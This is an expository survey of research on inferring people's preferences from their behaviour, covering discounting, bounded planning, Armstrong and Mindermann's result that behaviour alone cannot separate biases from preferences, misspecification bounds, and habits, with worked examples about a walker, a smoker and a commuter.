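A second observer assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the student cares about the paper and discounts naively, and splits the rest evenly between the other two hypotheses. After six days, this observer assigns a probability of 0.80 to her hardly caring. After the ninth day, the observer assigns 0.94 to her caring and discounting naively. The extra hypothesis helps much more once the paper is finished than while she is still waiting. If the session ended on the sixth day, both observers would reach the wrong conclusion, though the second would be less sure of it.

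### Two lasting rankings

In all these examples, the observer treats the undiscounted ranking as the real preference and the discounting as a bias. Both rankings recur across sessions, though, so persistence doesn't justify this choice. If Alice takes the same walk every day, she prefers the cafe every time she sets out and doughnuts every time she reaches the doughnut shop.

Beth's behaviour gives an observer a better reason to choose between the two rankings. She walks further to stop her later self from getting the doughnut, so she evidently endorses the ranking she has at the start. Alice takes no such precaution. An assistant that hid doughnut advertisements from Alice would be choosing a ranking for her, and nothing in her walk shows that she would welcome that.

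Even an observer who is sure the undiscounted ranking matters may be unable to recover it. Skalse and Abate illustrate hyperbolic discounting with someone at a gym who can take three steps in order: buy a membership (reward −1), exercise (−16), and enjoy the benefits (30). With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the front desk, so a naive person buys the membership. Once they are inside, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they go home.

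A second person gets 1 unit of pleasure from owning a membership card, dislikes exercise by 1 unit and gains no benefit from it. For this person, too, buying is worth 1 at the front desk and exercising is worth −1 inside. With the same noise, the two people behave identically in every situation at the gym. But the first would be 13 units better off overall by buying the membership and exercising, while the second does best by buying the card and going home. A coach who encouraged both to exercise would help only the first.

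Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is widespread. In almost any environment where episodes end, for every reward function a hyperbolic discounter might have, there is another that leads to the same behaviour but has a different best course of action under ordinary exponential discounting. The only exception is when the two kinds of discounting give the same relative weight to a reward one step away. More data from the same environment does not resolve the ambiguity. Evans and colleagues avoid much of the problem by assuming that the walker's unknown utilities belong to the restaurants. If they had allowed for a walker who enjoys turning left, they could have inferred less from Alice's walk.

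### Plans that run out

Alice ends up in the wrong place because her ranking changes. Other people want the same thing throughout but fail because they don't think far enough ahead. For example, a traveller might buy a non-refundable flight to Lisbon, discover that every flight home is full, and close the browser. She almost certainly wanted to go, since she bought the ticket, but someone who looked only at the outcome might conclude that she didn't.

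*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces Sequential Inverse Plan Search, a method for inferring goals from plans like hers. It assumes an agent that works as follows.

1. The agent draws a search budget at random, which limits how many future situations it will examine. Medium budgets are more likely than very large ones.
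2. It searches for a route towards its goal, usually but not always exploring the most promising situation next.
3. When the budget runs out, it settles for a partial plan that leads to a promising situation.
4. It carries out that plan, then draws a new budget and plans again. It also replans if something unexpected happens.

The observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan that such an agent might have made to reach it. After each new action, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it and less to the others. It plans further only for guesses whose plans have run out. This takes much less computation than the usual approach, which works out before the first action what the agent would do in every situation for every goal.

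In one test domain, Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Each key opens one door and then disappears. An agent that uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of a gem may never reach that gem. Under Sequential Inverse Plan Search, this is a plausible mistake for an agent that wants the gem but looks only a few steps ahead, so the failed plan still reveals the goal.

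Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on three other domains. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger across a small grid. Block Words is the block-stacking word game again, with only five possible words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker pursues one of 20 combinations of attacks on a set of servers. The baseline was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a softmax policy for each goal in advance. Because this computation often failed to finish, they also ran a version that was given the observed paths beforehand and could focus its computation on them. A real observer could not have the paths beforehand. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

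| Domain | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Baseline | Baseline that knows the paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Block Words | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

The baseline's 33 percent and 5 percent are no better than guessing among 3 and 20 goals. Those domains are too large for it to compute a policy in the time allowed, so the results give little evidence about whether softmax choice describes people less well. In Taxi, which has only 125 situations, the baseline finishes its computation and outperforms the new method. The paths also favoured the new method somewhat, because the inefficient ones came from the kind of replanning agent the method assumes. On paths from five human volunteers, the method still ranked the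 true goal first 79 percent of the time in the gem maze and 73 percent in Block Words.

A comparison with human observers is more relevant to the psychology. Eight people judged an agent's goal at intervals along ten paths in the gem maze, six of which were inefficient or failed. Sequential Inverse Plan Search's inferences correlated with their judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the baseline that was given the paths. The baseline makes errors when the agent turns back to fetch a forgotten key, because its assumption of softmax noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its steps for no reason.

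Eight observers is a very small sample, but *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 18 people in the gem maze and 27 in Block Words. It also extended the model to include slips of action and temporary confusion about the goal. In one sequence, an agent trying to spell "pear" stacks the blocks to read "paer". Human observers and the extended model both inferred the intended word straight away, while a softmax model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

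The extended model correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words, but it was not the best on every kind of mistake. When an agent in Block Words had to undo only one or two moves, the softmax model also matched people well, because a brief planning error looks much like a random slip. A more complex model of the user is therefore most useful for long detours and irreversible failures.

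### How far ahead a person looks

Sequential Inverse Plan Search uses typical planning limits that the researchers set beforehand. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, try to learn the limit from behaviour. They express it as an inference budget, the amount of computation that an agent puts into a decision.

The motivating example is an agent in a maze that walks to an orange star when both an orange and a blue star are easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the route to the orange star is hard to work out, even if that route is no longer than before. A limit on planning easily explains the switch. Softmax choice cannot, because its probabilities depend on how good each option is, regardless of how hard it is to discover. Many online bookings are probably similar. If the best fare requires a change of station that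 takes ten minutes to work out, a traveller who picks a worse one may just have stopped looking.

The method requires a planning procedure that can give an answer whenever it is stopped. Running such a procedure for 20 steps also yields the answers it would have given after 1, 2 or 10 steps, so an observer can compare many planning budgets with little more computation than the largest one requires. The observer then looks for the combination of rewards and budgets that best explains the recorded actions.

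Jacob and colleagues first tested this on simulated agents in a maze with five exits. Their model predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 percent for a softmax model. It recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, and the researchers attribute its remaining errors to the rewards it inferred for the exits. Even though these agents planned exactly as the model assumed, what they wanted was harder to infer than how far they looked ahead.

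They also applied the method to records of people playing games. In about 47,000 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour for another to identify, it predicted the intended colour about as well as a softmax model did. In chess it predicted 44.2 percent of moves, against 43.8 percent for the best rival method. As expected, the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, stronger opponents and slower games. But the researchers could assume that every chess player wanted to win, while an assistant can't assume that all travellers want the same hotel and differ only in how long they search.

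The same person also plans further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets planning depth vary with the situation but assumes a single, constant reward function. This suits a traveller who studies flight connections carefully but picks breakfast without thinking. If she also wants different things in the two situations, however, the model can represent that change only as a difference in how far she looks ahead.

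A person may plan far ahead and still overlook something. If a traveller never notices the city tax, her bookings will look like those of someone who doesn't mind paying it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers from people's actions which features of a situation they tend to neglect. In its experiments on small grids, standard inverse reinforcement learning sometimes failed to capture the behaviour of agents with limited attention.

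A newcomer to a service has a different limitation, because she is still finding out what each option is worth to her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that are still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can generally infer the agent's favourite action in each situation, but not how the other actions compare. Assuming softmax choice allows stronger conclusions, but the paper points out that a softmax agent would have to know the exact value of every option, which a beginner does not.

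*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) presents the most inclusive of the recent models, which combines several of these limits. It estimates preferences together with discounting, a tendency to look only one step ahead, imprecise choice, repetition of earlier actions and occasional lapses. The subjects are language models playing games about shared resources, each instructed to adopt one of 24 sets of priorities. The researchers can therefore compare the inferred priorities with stated ones, which studies of Alice lack. The two broadly agreed, with exceptions that varied by game and by language model.

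Abels and colleagues also found that a model fitted to choices in one game helped predict choices in the others, while preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently help. This is some evidence that joint inference can find preferences that carry over to a new situation, but it comes from language models and may not hold for people.

### What the modeller has to supply

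All these methods rely on assumptions that do not come from the observed behaviour. Inverse planning requires a list of goals and a description of the scene, and Sequential Inverse Plan Search also needs a planning procedure that resembles the person's own. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) does not need a list of goals because it represents them as short computer programs, so it can build goals that nobody specified in advance. But it still evaluates them with a particular model of a planner.

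*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the assumptions that economists and machine-learning researchers make to infer preferences from sequences of choices. These researchers often fix the discount factor in advance. Many also assume that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions, which excludes cases like the closed noodle shop. They may also set the reward of one action in each situation to a known value, for example by assuming that leaving a website without buying anything is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this value is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

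They use a simple reward function to show that a perfect fit proves little. It gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, so softmax choice reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. Applied to Alice, this function represents her as liking to turn left at a certain corner, so it would predict that she keeps turning left there after the doughnut shop has closed.

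A change in the environment can therefore separate explanations that fit equally well before it. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant, if the observer knows how the agent discounts future rewards and chooses. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) pursues the related idea of choosing the environments that reveal most about how a person thinks. This approach still assumes that the person's planner belongs to a particular family. When the planner could be anything, data alone provably cannot separate a person's biases from their preferences.

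One useful change would be to tell Alice about the nearer doughnut shop. If she hadn't known about it, she should go straight there next time, but if she is naive and easily tempted, she should set out for the cafe again. The observer has to see this second walk to tell which explanation is right.

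## One pattern of behaviour, opposite preferences: the result of Armstrong and Mindermann

A second walk helps an observer understand Alice only because the observer considers just a few ways she might plan. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) removed that restriction and proved that if a person's planning could take any form, no amount of behaviour reveals what the person wants. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

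Suppose a man smokes when he is alone after lunch but never when he is with his daughter. He may prefer to behave this way and plan well. He may prefer the opposite and plan so perversely that he always gets what he least wants. Or he may have no preferences and act by rote. The last two explanations are absurd, but they predict when he smokes as accurately as the first.

His friends would probably say that he is addicted and wants to quit, which also fits his behaviour. An assistant that agreed with them would help him stop, while one that thought he enjoyed smoking might remind him to buy another packet.

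### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

A planner, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's skills, biases and limits. Formally, a planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. Here, $R$ scores each action $a$ in each situation $s$ from −1 to 1, and a policy assigns one action to each situation. The pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ when $p(R)=\pi$.

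Armstrong and Mindermann construct three deliberately crude pairs, which they call degenerate.

- The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ returns $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Its partner is a reward of zero for everything.
- The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner is $R_\pi$, which gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
- The anti-greedy planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is $-R_\pi$.

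For the smoker, the three reward functions look like this:

| Situation | Action | Zero reward | $R_\pi$ | $-R_\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone after lunch | Smoke | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Alone after lunch | Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With his daughter | Smoke | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With his daughter | Refrain | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Under $R_\pi$, the greedy planner picks the larger number in each situation, so it smokes after lunch and refrains beside the daughter. Under $-R_\pi$, the anti-greedy planner picks the smaller number and does the same. The indifferent planner ignores the numbers. In symbols,

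$$p_\pi(0)=\pi, \qquad p_g(R_\pi)(s)=\arg\max_a R_\pi(s,a)=\pi(s),$$

$$(-p_g)(-R_\pi)=p_g(-(-R_\pi))=p_g(R_\pi)=\pi$$

The last line uses the definition of a negative planner, $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. The same reversal works on any explanation. If the friends are right that the man wants to quit, the reverse of their account fits his behaviour equally well. In it, he wants to keep smoking as much as they think he wants to stop, and every bias in his planning is reversed.

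The general theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that one such planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. The man's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, not even one that depends only on stamps. It rules out only planners that could not produce his behaviour under any reward function.

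### More evidence than any session provides

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the man's whole policy, including what he would do in situations that may never arise, such as a packet costing 100 euros or a colleague offering him a nicotine patch. A situation can also include everything that has happened to him so far. The observer can therefore predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching him.

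Accepting the patch doesn't settle what the man prefers, even though someone who accepts one presumably wants to quit. It only adds a row to the table: $R_\pi$ gives it 1, $-R_\pi$ gives it −1, and all three planners still predict it. Speaking is also behaviour, so anything he says about wanting to quit just adds another such row.

An observer who spends a single lunch break with him is much worse off. They see him smoke once, and have to guess the rest of the policy before they can try to explain it. More sessions would fill in the table, but would not show which explanation of the finished table is right. If explanations A and B always predict the same behaviour, their likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule:

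$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(B \mid \text{behaviour})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose an observer starts with odds of seven to three that the man smokes because he enjoys it rather than because he is addicted. If both explanations predict his behaviour equally well, watching him for a thousand lunch breaks won't change those odds.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the pair, compares this with a joke theory in physics, in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody could detect the angels, and their existence would make no practical difference. The choice of explanation does matter for preferences, because a machine may act on the one it adopts. In a comment on the post, a reader describes a machine that infers people drink coffee by mistake, because they don't really want it and just can't wake up without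 it. Another might infer that people avoid heroin by mistake, since they would want it once they had tried it.

### How costly a wrong guess can be

Regret measures how much a person loses when an assistant acts on the wrong reward function. If $V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward anyone could expect to obtain from situation $s$, and $V_R^\pi(s)$ is what the assistant's policy $\pi$ obtains, then

$$\text{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)=V_R^*(s)-V_R^\pi(s)$$

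When the planner is unknown, every policy the assistant could follow has some possible reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst case:

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\ \geq\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\text{Reg}(\pi',R)(s)$$

Suppose the assistant must choose whether to buy the man cigarettes, and that one choice is worth 1 to him and the other −1. The wrong choice leaves him 2 worse off than the right one. An assistant that always buys cigarettes, or never does, risks that full loss. If it tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1 whichever he prefers, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

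Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, pointed this out and advised them to emphasise simplicity more, because their contribution there was new. The bound also concerns the worst possible reward function, which may be one that nobody has. An assistant with good reason to think that most smokers want to quit could do much better on average, but it could not get that reason from the man's behaviour alone.

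An assistant can also change the behaviour it is trying to interpret. If it shows the man cigarette adverts and he smokes more, the adverts may have made him want more cigarettes, or they may have overridden his judgement without changing what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant maximising expected reward could gain by overriding him even if it assigns the first explanation a low probability, provided the new wants it gives him are easy enough to satisfy.

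### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has four steps.

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward function can get the policy by running one on the other. A program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
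2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. To compute $R_\pi$, for example, run the policy and return 1 if the action matches.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as a compatible pair can be.
4. A realistic explanation has to specify more, such as how much the man wants to quit and how far craving distorts his choices in each situation. It is probably longer.

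Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair adds 20, and a realistic explanation adds 300. A common simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit. The degenerate pair then starts out $2^{280}$ times more probable than the realistic explanation, and no observation can change that.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. In one experiment the number came from people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would need details like these for every bias. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their own minds, so the explanation would include facts about whoever is judging as well as the smoker. One NeurIPS reviewer first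 found the assumption unjustified but accepted it after they replied. Another objected that the paper contained no experiments with people.

Simplicity also fails to separate a realistic explanation from its mirror image, which differs only by a couple of minus signs. Which of the two is longer depends on the programming language, and even ten extra bits would make an explanation about 1,000 times less probable. In a language whose built-in search command finds the smallest number rather than the largest, the perverse planner could be shorter.

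The result depends on the language. The length of a description differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as you like. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the friends' explanation of the smoker and every other explanation takes a million characters. Occam's razor would then favour the friends' explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", but anyone who designs a language to make the right explanation short must already know what that explanation is.

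Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule them out, but it would still allow a pair that describes a smoker as acting by rote in the morning and greedily in the afternoon.

### Ambiguity that does less damage

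Researchers call a reward identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. Rewards are also hard to identify for other, less serious reasons. If smoking is worth 1 to the man and refraining 0, multiplying both numbers by 20 and adding 10 changes none of his preferences. An assistant that can't tell these versions apart will make the same decisions with either.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function preserve its ranking of all policies in a given environment. There are three kinds, which can be combined. The first multiplies the reward by a positive number. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The third is potential shaping, in which, for example, the man gains a bonus when he takes out a packet and loses an equivalent amount when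 he puts it away.

If the observer knows how a person plans, a change of environment can remove other ambiguity, as with Alice's second walk. For example, a man who is known to plan well and joins the other smokers in the yard may want nicotine or company. The observer could tell which by seeing whether he still goes out to smoke when the others are away.

Fixing the reward of one action in advance can help too. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues examine how people read fiction sold in instalments. A reader may buy an episode because it is good or because they expect the next one to be better. Lee and colleagues separate present enjoyment from anticipation by assuming that giving up the story is worth zero, both at that moment and afterwards. *GLADIUS*, a 2025 method that Rawat and Rust also cover, requires an action with a known reward as well.

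These recent methods assume that people plan well apart from influences that look random to the observer. Without that assumption, a known zero does not rule out the smoker's mirror image, because zero with its sign reversed is still zero. A new environment does not rule it out either, because the perverse planner can be just as perverse there.

### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

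People judge one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. If the man throws away three packets in a week and buys a fourth, most of his friends will think he is struggling to quit. The theorem applies to his friends as much as to a machine, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. However, they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A designer who builds seemingly universal assumptions into a machine may therefore be using those of only one group.

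Looking inside a person might help show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will win. If she were a computer program, reading her code could show which explanation is right. But the reader would have to know that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents it, and a human brain doesn't have labels.

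Christiano (2015) had already argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that unlimited data would not be enough. He too imagined an observer who knows a person's whole policy, but he also gave the observer unlimited computing power. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano thought that researchers had made very little progress on this problem in the general case.

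A perfect model of the smoker predicts that he will light up after lunch, so an assistant that copied the model would light up too. Christiano argued that to do better for the smoker than he does for himself, the assistant needs to know which of his actions are mistakes, and that predicting his behaviour more accurately doesn't help with that. He doubted that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing all of human behaviour. He accepted that simple models of error work for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but thought they wouldn't work for designing a city.

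### Learning the planner from examples

If nobody can write down how people plan, a program might learn it from examples. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed in every test that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. A demonstrator could still be perverse in all of them, so they also assumed either that the observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

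For the smoker, the first option would mean watching him do something with an obvious aim, such as catching a train, and using what that shows about his planning to interpret his smoking. This would fail if craving distorts his choices about cigarettes but not about trains. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

Their demonstrators were simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each came with and without softmax noise. Shah and colleagues scored every method by how much real reward an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. The table gives the average across all 12 types, as a share of the maximum.

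| Method | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Assume optimal choice | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last method inferred rewards badly but predicted behaviour well. After Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72 percent of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner. This shows the theorem's problem in practice, because the method that predicted the agents' actions better had learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

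Shah and colleagues were cautious about the better results. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning program collected 98 percent of the maximum, while the two successful learning methods collected 87 and 89 percent. They concluded that the neural network's approximations hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. No humans took part, so the experiment does not show whether real people are regular enough for the method to work.

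Later work makes similar trade-offs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the link between rewards and behaviour from cases with known rewards. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has people demonstrate a task to a robot, directs their attention to features they may have neglected, and then has them demonstrate it again. It assumes their preferences stay the same while their attention changes. Similarly, an observer might show the smoker what he spends on cigarettes in a year. If he then smoked less, the observer would conclude that he had always cared about the money but had not been thinking about it. Someone who rejected the assumption could say the figure had changed what he wants.

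### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Most researchers assume a particular planner, knowing that it is not quite right. Their model is then misspecified, meaning that it does not include the process that produced the behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the inferred reward.

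Their first result is that a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. If actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, they can construct, for any set of observed actions, a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward function is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the observer saw.

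Their second answer is more encouraging. Write $\theta^*$ for the numbers that define the true reward function and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\ \leq\ \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $D$ is the divergence between the real and assumed probabilities of each action, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant $c$ measures how sharply behaviour responds to changes in the reward. Halving $D$, the error in the planner, therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

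The main condition is that behaviour depends smoothly on the reward. Roughly, if raising the value of cigarettes makes the man less likely to choose chewing gum, raising it further must not make gum more likely again. Hong and colleagues found simple cases that break this condition, though many common biases satisfied it in their simulations. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

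Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The test used a program trained to imitate all ten players, and the observer had to infer the pad's position from how the program flew. The inferred position became more accurate as the assumed planner changed from a near-perfect pilot to one more like these players. Because the program was trained on all ten people together, the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for one person.

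Skalse and Abate looked for guarantees that hold for every possible reward function. Their 2023 analysis found that an observer who assumes softmax choice can be wrong in a fairly wide range of ways. If the person takes every action with some probability, and the best actions most often, this observer still infers a reward function with the right optimal policies. To recover the full ranking of policies, the observer can be wrong only about $\beta$, the parameter for how reliably the person acts on the preference. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no such guarantee if that assumption is even slightly wrong.

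None of the standard models is robust to a mistake about how much the person discounts the future, and the refundable deposit helps to explain why. Suppose the observer thinks the man values a reward one step later at 90 percent of the same reward now. A bonus of 90 for taking out a packet would then cancel a penalty of 100 for putting it away one step later. If he really values the later reward at 95 percent, the two add up to $90-95=-5$. With a deposit a hundred times larger, the total would be −500, which could outweigh everything else he cares about.

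Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that this can happen however small the mistake is, whether it concerns discounting or what the person's actions lead to. They suggest that restricting the possible reward functions in advance, for instance by ruling out enormous deposits, might avoid some of these failures, provided that the true reward function isn't excluded.

They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. If smoking is worth 0.01 to the man and an observer infers −0.01, the error is small but reverses the advice. Inferring 100 when the true value is 1 is a much larger error, but it may not change the advice.

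These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, while Shah and colleagues allow only planners that are nearly rational or that the observer can study on tasks with known aims. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for a planner close to the assumed one, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every reward function. A more accurate model of the smoker may well improve an assistant's guesses about him without guaranteeing that they are right.

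An observer who models the smoker's choices with a softmax can misjudge how erratic he is and still reach the right conclusion about smoking, as long as what he does most often is also best by his own standards. But if addiction makes him smoke on most days when he would be better off refraining, the observer will wrongly conclude that he wants to smoke.

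## A commuter who ignores a shortcut: habits and rules of thumb mistaken for preferences

The smoker may go on smoking after he has stopped wanting to, and people can also keep up ordinary habits after the original reason has gone, without being addicted. Suppose a commuter walks home along the station road because it was the shortest route when he started his job. The council then opens a path through the park that would save him ten minutes, but he keeps taking the station road. An observer who assumes that he plans his route will conclude that he likes something about that road.

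In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues tested whether observers allow for habit in such cases. They showed 264 adults a map on which a figure travelled home from work by the shortest route, twice for some participants and eight times for others. Then a shortcut opened, and participants predicted the next journey. Among those who had seen two journeys, 94 percent expected the figure to take the shortcut, compared with 86 percent of those who had seen eight.

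The figure stayed on the old route. When the researchers asked why, 43 percent of the first group and 57 percent of the second answered with words such as "habit", "routine" or "autopilot". People rarely predicted habitual behavior, but they readily thought of habit once they had something odd to explain.

Whether observers predicted it too rarely depends on what real commuters do, which the experiment didn't measure. Gershman and colleagues cite a study in which most people walking through a virtual maze overlooked half of the available shortcuts after repeating a route nine times. That suggests observers expect too much planning, though a virtual maze is not much like a real walk home.

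In a follow-up, 51 people read about Bob, who has just moved to a new town and may form a habit of taking his usual route. They put the chance of his missing a new shortcut at about 0.3 after five days of commuting. Their estimate was still below 0.5 after 20 days and levelled off at around 0.5. Another 33 people answered the same questions without any mention of habit, and their answers hardly changed with the number of days.

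### A doorknob that turns the wrong way

People may expect more planning on a journey than in a brief, familiar movement. Gershman and colleagues therefore switched to a man starting a new job who has been warned that his office doorknob jams if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants predicted what he would do on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average answer was 83 when the doorknobs in his home turned clockwise and 41 when they turned anticlockwise, so in the second case participants leaned slightly towards expecting him to jam the door despite the warning.

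Other participants learned that the man had jammed the door and trapped a colleague inside for the day. When his doorknobs at home turned anticlockwise, 32 of 41 people attributed the mistake to habit, and only one thought he had wanted to trap the colleague. When his doorknobs at home turned clockwise, 27 called it an accident and five suspected he had done it on purpose. A separate group also blamed him less when habit could explain the mistake.

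Two more experiments varied the man's state of mind. When he was used to turning knobs anticlockwise, the average prediction was 33 if he turned this one at once because he was late, and 64 if he hesitated first. Hesitation made no difference when his habit was correct. Participants also expected more mistakes when he was thinking hard about a meeting with his boss, especially if his habit was to turn knobs the wrong way.

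These judgements fit what psychologists know about real habits, which grow with consistent practice and are more likely to control behaviour when people are rushed or distracted. An assistant could use some of the same clues, such as how quickly the user clicks, but it usually can't tell whether she is distracted, and it has no record of the booking sites she used before this one.

### Stored values and planning

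In one influential account, two systems compete to control behaviour. The planning system uses a model of the world to work out where each action leads. The habit system stores one number for each action in each situation, a running average of the rewards that followed it in the past. After each reward $r$, it adjusts the stored value $V$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

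Suppose every walk along the station road is worth 4 to the commuter, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $V$ starts at zero. The road's stored value is 1.44 after two walks and 3.33 after eight. The path through the park would be worth 6, but he has never taken it, so its stored value is zero. If he chooses by softmax over the stored values with $\beta = 1$, he takes the station road with probability 0.81 after two walks and 0.97 after eight. If he instead consults a map and applies the same softmax to the true values, 4 and 6, he takes the path with probability 0.88.

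Looking up a stored value takes far less effort than planning, and it usually leads to the same choice as long as nothing changes. Gershman and colleagues therefore don't regard habits as irrational in general. A habit leads to the wrong choice when the world or the person's wants have changed and the stored value is out of date.

Some researchers doubt that habits store rewards. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) argues that a system driven entirely by reward cannot represent behaviour that no longer depends on its outcome. Over a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that people tend to repeat an action simply because they have done it before. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) supports this idea with a computational model of 60 people's behaviour in which habits grew through repetition alone.

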